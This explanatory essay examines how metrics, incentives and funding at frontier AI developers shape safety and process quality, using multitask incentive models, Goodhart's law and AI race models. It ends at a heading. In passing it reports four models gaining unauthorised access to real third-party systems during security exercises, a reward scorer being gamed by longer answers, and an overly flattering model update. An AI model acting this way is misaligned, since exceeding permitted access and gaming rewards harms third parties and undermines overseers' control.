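# How metrics and incentives in AI organisations affect safety and process quality

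## How AI developers measure success and fund their work

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Like most companies, they judge their progress by numbers, such as scores on standard tests, weekly users, revenue and the date of the next release. Other important things are much harder to measure, such as how carefully a team tested a model, how easily another engineer could repair it a year later, or how much it harmed people who never bought it. Whether a company neglects these in favour of what is easy to measure depends on who looks at which numbers and on how the company is funded.

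### From training to release

A chatbot model starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a program an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the program until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. Researchers are the main users of the measures from this stage, chiefly the prediction error and the computing power used to reduce it. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), staff begin by fine-tuning the base model on examples of ideal responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces answers, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice of measure directly shapes the product here, because the model will do more of whatever the scorer rewards.

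Developers then evaluate the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it tests models on datasets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treats the results as a proxy for how useful a model is to users. Experts inside the company also spend time talking with each new model, which staff call "vibe checks". Benchmarks are standard tests that many developers use. Researchers use benchmark scores to compare training methods, while executives and investors use them to compare companies.

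Developers also test their models for safety. Frontier developers generally have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A test or review that a model must pass before release is a launch-blocking check, while other results only inform the release decision. Companies often call their work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related harms "responsible AI".

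A product manager, who is responsible for how a product does with its users, often wants evidence from real use before a full launch. In an A/B test, the company gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares their behaviour. Good A/B results can outweigh doubts that nobody has quantified. The news item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 based on good A/B results, although some testers had found the model slightly "off".

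Executives decide whether to release a model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Executives also watch their rivals. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's then-current model on many measures, and Google's chatbot was gaining users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by declaring a temporary "code red" and telling staff to pause other initiatives and put ChatGPT first, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies' internal goals typically reward releases and growth, while safety reviewers have no veto. They argue largely by analogy with disasters in other fields, so their claim about what is typical of AI companies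 is better treated as a hypothesis.

After release, product managers track usage. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are far easier to count than whether people got what they came for, and OpenAI sets targets for active users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), OpenAI wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, reached about 910 million, and aims for 2.75 billion by 2030.

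Safety staff monitor for misuse and incidents, and what they find can cost the company money. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion revenue for the period. Anthropic keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement means less revenue.

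Investors are furthest from the work. A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and Anthropic filed one in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) lists measures from it, including the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year (more than 11,900) and revenue per employee (more than $6.6 million). Another measure was net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier, as a group, now spend roughly nine times as much. None of these figures measures the quality of testing. The prospectus devotes 94 of its 335 pages to risk, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), but it describes risk in words rather than numbers.

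### Outcomes, processes and costs to others

An outcome measure records results, such as a benchmark score, revenue, daily users or the number of incidents. A process measure records how people did the work, such as whether they ran the required tests or completed a review. A safety team could measure its performance by the number of incidents last quarter or by the share of required tests it completed before release. Managers can hold people accountable for their results, which is called outcome accountability, or ask them to justify how they reached a decision, which is called process accountability.

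Both kinds of measure can mislead. Serious incidents are rare, so a quarter without one may reflect care, luck, or a failure to look. Process measures encourage box-ticking, and Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that carry out risk-management steps for their own sake, without affecting the risk. They also describe how developers of an American health-care model used the cost of past treatment as a seemingly sensible proxy for how ill a patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been worried about bias.

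Process quality is how carefully and reliably an organisation builds, tests, documents, reviews and monitors its systems, whatever the result on a given occasion. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security exercises it ran in an outside firm's test environment. The environment allowed internet access despite instructions prohibiting it. A count of incidents would have shown no problem until this happened, but a record of whether someone had verified before each run that the environment was closed might have exposed the problem earlier.

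Poor process quality often leaves technical debt, the extra work created later by shortcuts that make a system quicker to build but harder to change or check. Suppose engineers on a deadline patch the program that filters training data and don't document the change. The model ships on time, but a year later a colleague investigating a dangerous answer can't tell which documents went into training and has to reconstruct the filter before investigating further. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations tend to undervalue this kind of maintenance, even though the people who do it are often the ones who notice risk building up.

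A company's decisions can create externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who make the decisions. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, gives the example of a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's prospectus counts harms only as potential costs to Anthropic, and that its separate disclosures about public benefit describe "effort rather than results". This is an opinion piece by someone who runs a register of AI harms and wants companies to publish more about them. The accounting point holds regardless, although lawsuits and regulation can shift some of the costs back to shareholders.

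Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer uses to reduce the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. The developer's other work needs the same resources. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more of it than it has. Computing time used for a safety test could therefore have served a paying customer or trained the next model. If the company measures and rewards only some of these uses, economists would expect effort to shift towards those uses, a pattern they call the multitask problem.

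### Where the money comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company and have relied largely on investors' money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, as Jacobs reported in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. It raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to its prospectus, which the commentator Zvi quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Some of that came from Amazon and Google as loans that later convert into shares. Suppliers are often investors too. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares if its public listing went ahead, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*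 (2026).

Other frontier developers belong to larger businesses. Google and Meta can draw on advertising revenue, and the rocket company SpaceX owns xAI. Even these parent companies have sought outside money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). According to the news story *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), Meta sought up to $95 billion from selling shares, and SpaceX signed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

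The rest of the money comes from customers. OpenAI has about 100 million paying subscribers, only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and it began showing advertisements in 2026. In the third quarter of that year, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Nolan attributes the loss mostly to expensive computing power bought at short notice (*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

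These companies need to grow to pay for computing. They must book data-centre capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Its income is less certain, since around 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use and can cut back. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, which would have to grow by about half to cover those five contracts alone.

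Growth in turn depends on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and rivals keep cutting prices on older ones. Most of the computing bill goes towards developing new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own internal use. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a flywheel in which computing power yields better models, which bring in more users, whose revenue pays for more computing power. A long delay for safety testing interrupts that cycle while the fixed payments continue. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors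 without similar constraints.

These pressures affect some companies more than others. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and from 2027 it can cancel some of its contracts, including a very large one with SpaceX, at 90 days' notice. It also postponed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, so a developer under these pressures can still accept a delay. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI has less financial room for delay because its spending is on track to exceed its income by $45 billion in 2026 and by $40 billion in 2027, when revenue is expected to triple to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI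 expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

### Three questions for the evidence

Whether these pressures make AI less safe involves three separate questions: whether measures change behaviour, whether competition changes safety investment, and whether either changes actual harm. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. A bonus for shipping on time might lead an engineer to skip a test without changing the company's safety budget. A rival's launch might lead executives to halve the testing period, but this would cause no harm if the missed weeks of testing would have found nothing.

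Economic theory can show what follows from stated assumptions about what people want and know. For example, race models assume that rivals divide their effort between being first and being safe. Such models help identify which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they cannot establish that real companies satisfy them. Experiments can isolate cause and effect because researchers randomly assign participants to different incentives. They mostly provide evidence about behaviour in short tasks with small stakes. Other industries have firms under real financial pressure and long accident records, so they are the best place to look for effects on harm, provided that AI companies resemble airlines or hospitals in the ways that matter.

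Evidence from inside AI companies is more directly relevant but weaker on causes. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people doing responsible AI work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average, and only two of the 161 ran controlled experiments. Interviews are useful for learning how staff experience deadlines and rewards, but they are poor evidence of what would have happened under different ones. The review also offers little evidence about Chinese developers, since only nine of the studies included any participants from Asia. Software and company records show what people did rather than what they remember, though companies choose which records to publish. A case report can trace how a measure led to a decision and then to harm, but investigators pick cases because something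 went wrong, so these reports can't show how often that happens. Attempted remedies could in principle test all three questions at once, if a company changed what it rewards and someone compared the harm that followed with the harm at a similar company that changed nothing.

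## Why rewarding measured results can reduce unmeasured care

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr argued in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" that people find out which activities bring rewards, then do those and neglect the rest. One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. Managers cause the problem partly because they like criteria that look objective, but what they most want is often hard to count. An AI company that hopes for thorough testing but promotes people for launches would be making the same mistake.

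Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so it can make sense to reward one and hope for the other. An AI company needs both speed and care. Whether it should reward only speed depends on how much care it would lose, and Kerr's article offers no way to work that out.

### The multitask model

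The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants several things from a worker but can't observe the worker's effort. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task, at some personal cost. This effort benefits the employer and produces measurements, each reflecting effort plus random error. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a set amount for each unit of measured performance. Because the worker dislikes risk, pay that depends on a noisy measure has to be higher on average than fixed pay to be equally attractive. The best contract maximises the benefit to the employer minus the costs of the worker's effort and risk, given that the worker will choose the effort that suits them best.

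Noisy measurement is a reason for weak rewards even when there is only one task. Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that if a unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, the best bonus per unit is 1/(1 + rkσ²), where r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, k is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If r and k are both 1, the best bonus is 1 for a perfect measure, 0.5 when the variance is 1, and 0.1 when it is 9.

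When a job involves several tasks, the best bonus for one also depends on how well the employer can measure the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without any. If the homeowner pays a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours spent on speed earn the contractor more money, so the contractor spends no time on detail. If the homeowner pays a fixed price, the contractor has no financial reason to prefer either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the finishing date is easy to measure.

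That result depends on strong assumptions. An hour on one task must be as tiring as an hour on the other, the unmeasured task must be essential, and the contractor must be willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that with more general costs the best bonus for an employee need not be zero. They also assume that pay rises linearly with measured performance, which they think fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. The model therefore applies more directly to a quarterly bonus than to a promotion.

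### A worked example

The following example is an original illustration, not one from the paper. An engineer chooses an amount of measured effort x, such as work on new features, and an amount of care y, such as extra testing. The company pays a bonus b for each unit of x. It pays nothing for y, but the engineer gets satisfaction m from each unit of it. The engineer maximises

bx + my − x²/2 − y²/2 − cxy

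The squared terms mean that each further unit of effort costs the engineer more than the last. The number c, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. When c is positive, doing more of one makes the other more costly, as when both compete for the same afternoon. At the best choice, a little more of either task brings no further gain, so b = x + cy and m = y + cx. Solving these two equations gives

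x = (b − cm)/(1 − c²) and y = (m − cb)/(1 − c²)

Let c be 0.5 and m be 1. When the company raises the bonus from 1 to 2, measured effort rises from 0.67 to 2 and care falls from 0.67 to 0. The engineer values care as much as before, since m hasn't changed, but an hour of care now means giving up twice as much bonus.

Suppose each unit of feature work and each unit of care is worth 2 to the company. If the employer can measure feature work perfectly and care not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best bonus in this example at the value of feature work minus c times the value of care, or 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Raising the bonus to 2 would pay the engineer the full value of the feature work and triple the measured effort, but it would reduce the combined gain to the company and the engineer from 2.67 to 2. The bonus can also be too low, since at 0.5 the engineer does no feature work.

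If each unit of care is also worth 0.5 to people outside the company, the bonus that is best for everyone falls to 0.75. The company still does best with a bonus of 1, so even a company that designs its pay perfectly for itself will reward speed more strongly than is best for everyone.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence of care

A company could try to reward safety too, for example with a bonus for every year without a serious incident. But serious incidents are rare. Suppose the chance of one is 1% per launch for a careful team and 3% for a careless team, and that launches are independent. In a year with 12 launches, a careful team has an 89% chance of a clean record (0.99¹²) and a careless team has a 69% chance (0.97¹²), so most careless teams would also get the bonus.

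A manager would learn little from such a record. If half of all teams are careful, then 56% of the teams with clean records are careful, barely better than a guess. Punishing teams for incidents is also unfair, since 27% of the teams that have had one are careful. A careless team's chance of a clean record falls below 5% only after 99 launches, and by then even a careful team has only a 37% chance.

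Construction companies have the same problem, although they have far more accidents to count. They commonly compare themselves by the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a company with one injury in that time has a rate of 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. In records from ten companies, the paper found that 96% to 98% of the variation in this rate was random and that the rate had no association with deaths. Past rates became useful for predicting future ones only with at least 100 months of data. The paper gives the size of the dataset as 3.26 trillion worker-hours over 15 years, which can't be right, because it would mean an average of about 11 million full-time workers at each company. The confidence intervals don't depend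 on that figure, because they are calculated from a company's own injury count and hours worked.

Holmström showed in 1979 that adding a measure to a contract improves it only if the measure gives new information about what the worker did. In burglary insurance, for example, whether a burglary happens is evidence about the customer's precautions, but the size of the loss adds nothing if precautions don't affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer should then charge the customer a fixed sum for any burglary and cover the rest. Similarly, an AI company learns something about a team's care from whether a preventable failure occurs, but perhaps nothing more from how many users it affects. A record of which tests the team ran adds information that an incident count lacks, which is the main argument for process measures.

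### How pressure makes a measure worse

A measure that works well at first can get worse once people start to rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

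The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. An imperfect score reflects both quality and error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for errors that happened to raise it. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score, it should expect that version to do somewhat worse on a fresh test, even if nobody has cheated.

In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, the relationship between a measure and its goal holds in the normal range but breaks down outside it. For example, scores on a coding test might track real skill well between 20% and 80%, but near 100%, the last few points might depend mostly on guessing the intended meaning of badly written questions.

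The causal form of Goodhart's law arises when someone changes a measure without changing what it is supposed to indicate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long. If an automatic scorer learns to favour length, training a model to score higher produces longer answers that are no better.

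A measure can fail adversarially, when people manipulate it for their own goals. Holmström describes how the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling existing customers more products and measured their performance daily. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties.

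A company can reduce manipulation by weakening rewards, because people then gain less from it. Weaker rewards don't prevent the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which affects anyone who chooses by an imperfect score.

The harm from selecting for high scores depends on how large the measure's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, selecting for ever higher scores gradually becomes less useful. If very large errors are common enough, it eventually makes the true result worse. For that second case, the paper suggests a rough limit on how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1%, as a developer does when it releases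 the best of 100 candidate models, would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A high correlation across all models is therefore little assurance about the top-scoring one. The figures don't show that choosing that model does harm, because whether benchmark errors are of this kind is an empirical question.

### Leaving technical debt to others

Technical debt is also a multitask problem, because a shortcut raises this month's output but causes problems later. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a similar case, in which a worker uses equipment to produce goods and must also maintain it. The employer can measure the goods but not the maintenance. If the employer owns the equipment and pays for output, the worker neglects maintenance entirely, so a fixed wage is better when maintenance matters enough. A contractor who owns the equipment bears any loss in its value, so strong rewards for output are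 safer. They may even be necessary, because the contractor could otherwise be too cautious with the equipment.

The fast-food industry fitted this pattern at the time. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, before costs, while salaried managers of chain-owned restaurants typically received no explicit performance pay. The chains may have had other reasons for this difference, but it is hard to explain if strong incentives are always best.

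An AI company's code, training data and testing tools resemble equipment that belongs to the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers a single period, but how long people stay also matters. Suppose a shortcut saves an engineer three days now but adds one day of work a month for whoever maintains the code over the next year. The company loses nine days overall. An engineer who will change teams in two months does only two days of the extra work, so the shortcut still saves them a day. Shared ownership has a similar effect on people who stay. If five engineers divide the maintenance equally, the one who took the shortcut does only 2.4 of the 12 extra days. A bonus for shipping early makes the shortcut more attractive still.

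This suggests giving each part of the system a named owner who will be around for a while. In Holmström and Milgrom's model it is never best to make two people jointly responsible for the same task, but for a different reason, because both would have to bear the risk of a noisy measure. Deferred pay could also help. Holmström argues that pay should depend on information that arrives late, and thinks executives can often still sell their share options too soon. Deferred pay would be harder to arrange for engineers, since a manager would have to trace a slow month back to a shortcut someone took a year earlier.

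### Pride, judgement, reputation and tasks that help each other

Many engineers test their work carefully whether or not anyone pays them to. The model relies on this, because a fixed wage achieves nothing if people do no work without a bonus. In the worked example, raising professional pride (m) from 1 to 1.5 returns care to 0.67 even with a bonus of 2. A company whose engineers take great pride in their work can therefore offer stronger bonuses and still get careful work, but as long as speed and care compete, each increase in the bonus reduces care.

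Managers can also use their judgement. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the research after Kerr for reducing reward systems to pay plans and ignoring the other ways companies influence behaviour. A manager who reads the code and talks to the team can notice care that no statistic measures. But this takes time and expertise, and it gives engineers a reason to make their work look careful, for example by writing long test reports.

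Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage unmeasured care. Holmström considers the damage to Wells Fargo's reputation by far the greatest harm the bank suffered from its fake accounts. The prospect of such damage gives companies a reason to protect things they don't measure, but at Wells Fargo the damage came only after the practice was discovered. Individuals, meanwhile, may favour work that helps their own careers. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm* gives the example of a surgeon who spends a hospital's money on tasks that help the surgeon's career elsewhere. In AI, another employer can see that a researcher's model topped a benchmark but not the failure that a patient reviewer prevented.

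The most serious objection is that speed and care may help each other. Automated tests catch mistakes before they delay a release, and clear code is quicker to change. In that case c is negative, and rewarding speed increases care. With c at −0.5 and m at 1, raising the bonus from 1 to 2 increases care from 2 to 2.67. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the optimal reward for the measured task is also higher when the tasks complement each other.

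Theory alone doesn't determine whether c is positive or negative in a given company, and the answer probably depends on the time span. Writing a test delays this week's release but may speed up next month's, so an engineer with a Friday deadline sees a conflict that someone planning for the year doesn't. Some safety work may never speed up development. A model that could help someone build a weapon may work well for every other user, so finding the problem only delays the launch. The multitask argument is therefore likely to be stronger for tests of rare and dangerous behaviour than for ordinary software quality.

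### Gaming process measures

Companies can also split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak rewards. An AI company could pay its product team bonuses for launches and assign testing to a separate safety team that doesn't receive them. This only partly solves the problem, because an employer can't always separate output from quality. For example, the product team still writes the code and can rush it.

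The company must also judge the safety team. Incident counts are too noisy, so it might use a process measure, such as the share of required tests that the team completes before launch. The team can raise that share by doing more testing, but also by running the quickest version of each test or arguing for a shorter list.

Holmström models this kind of manipulation with a measure that counts useful and useless effort equally. Suppose each unit of useful effort is worth 1, useless effort is worth nothing, and each kind costs the worker half the square of its amount. A worker paid *a* per measured unit will put in *a* units of each kind, so the combined gain to employer and worker is *a* − *a*², which is greatest when *a* is 0.5. When *a* is 1, the full value of a useful unit, the gain is zero because the cost of the effort equals the value it produces. Strong rewards for completed checks can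 therefore be as wasteful as strong rewards for launches.

Process measures can also fail when everyone is honest. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, argue that people who must justify their methods often choose whatever their judges already accept. If the accepted method is poor, process accountability can entrench it. Laboratory experiments tend to favour process accountability, but Patil and colleagues point out that experimenters usually don't tell participants which methods the evaluators prefer. Participants therefore have to think for themselves, whereas employees generally know what their evaluators prefer. Entrenched methods are a particular problem in AI safety testing, because a list of required tests written for last year's models may miss what newer models can do.

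Advocates of outcome accountability want people to answer for results and choose their own methods, which rewards luck when failures are rare. Some process measures are easier to verify than others. A reviewer can rerun a sample of tests and compare the results, but has no comparable way to check whether the people in a meeting about releasing a model took the risks seriously.

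## Economic models of competition and spending on safety

The multitask model describes one company and its staff, but even a company that rewarded its staff perfectly might spend too little on safety if a rival that spent less could launch first. Race models show what this effect depends on. In some economic models of ordinary competition between firms that sell AI products, however, competition makes firms spend more on safety.

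### An early race model

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

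Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − e. The gain is therefore εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

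s = µ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, and with µ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. Halving enmity in the two-team case reduces it to zero. A higher µ also reduces the risk, because skill then decides more of the race and a team gains less by cutting corners.

More information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the example know their own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When capabilities are public, the size of the leading team's lead limits how much safety it can choose and still win. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

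Extra teams increase the risk when capabilities are either public or completely unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

The teams in this model have no customers or budgets, and they choose their safety level once. Later models change these assumptions, and some of the results change with them.

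### Racing when winning is a bad bet

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to build AGI first, but it has less left to spend on lowering the risk of "doom". In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

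In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI in markets below a critical size, which have fewer firms, but expects it to do the firm more harm than good in larger ones. Firms in larger markets race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026, the policy school where two of the authors work).

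An original example with made-up numbers shows why a firm might race to build AGI that it would not build if it had no rivals. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, whichever of two firms builds it. AGI without a disaster is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the other, and a disaster costs each firm 300. The expected payoff from winning is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. If a rival is certain to build it, a firm that stays out can expect −90. A firm that joins and has an even chance of winning can expect −55, halfway between −20 and −90. Joining is therefore better than staying out, although both firms would get 0 if neither built AGI.

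If the disaster cost 600 instead of 300, joining would still be better than staying out by 35, because the firm faces the same expected cost from the disaster either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on this kind of cancellation to argue that rivals will race however large the catastrophe. But the cost cancels out only if the firm expects its rival to go ahead regardless. If the rival would stop when the firm stopped, the firm would be choosing between −20 for going ahead and 0 for stopping, so it would stop. The example also leaves out the extra danger when two firms hurry each other.

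Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely if the market is below the critical size, because firms can then pursue safety as well as speed, but more likely if the market is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore make doom more likely in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care. To apply these results, a government would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size. That depends partly on how bad firms think a disaster would be for them, which is hard to observe.

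### When one firm's restraint spreads

In the same model, one firm can sometimes make the race safer by committing to spend more on safety and move more slowly. If rivals believe it, they have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Such a promise is hard to make believable, because a firm that has persuaded its rivals to slow down may then gain by speeding up.

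Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about restraint by one firm. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy what all of them own, so each lab bears only part of the risk it adds. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' combined payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down, but less than they would if they followed it too.

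Gan also estimates how much of the race the prize explains. At racing speed, a lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risks, by at least 0.083. Impatience and the sharing of risk among labs would explain only 0.0075 of that threshold, so the prize has to explain the rest. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the model's labs would choose to race at that speed. The result therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that real labs are in one.

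Other models let firms observe and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is intermediate, both racing and "pacing", in which the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, are equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. A large enough danger therefore does deter these firms from racing, because each can expect the other to respond if it pauses. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, since a firm that resumes racing can build a larger lead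 before its rival notices.

Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they have stopped, and that suspect their rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, both continue until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Somewhat faster detection of a rival's decision to stop can make things worse, because each firm then prefers to wait for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again.

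These models suggest a different conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues' model. Teams that choose only once learn nothing useful from seeing a close rival except how much they could gain by cutting corners, but firms that can respond to each other can slow down together when they see each other's progress. Frontier developers release models every few months, so their situation is closer to a series of choices than a single one, though they do much of their training in secret. Sharing discoveries would have a stronger effect than sharing information about progress. In Gan's model, labs that published every finding immediately would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because none of them could get ahead. Real open releases fall well short of this because they are delayed and leave out some of the research.

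### When accidents cost the seller money

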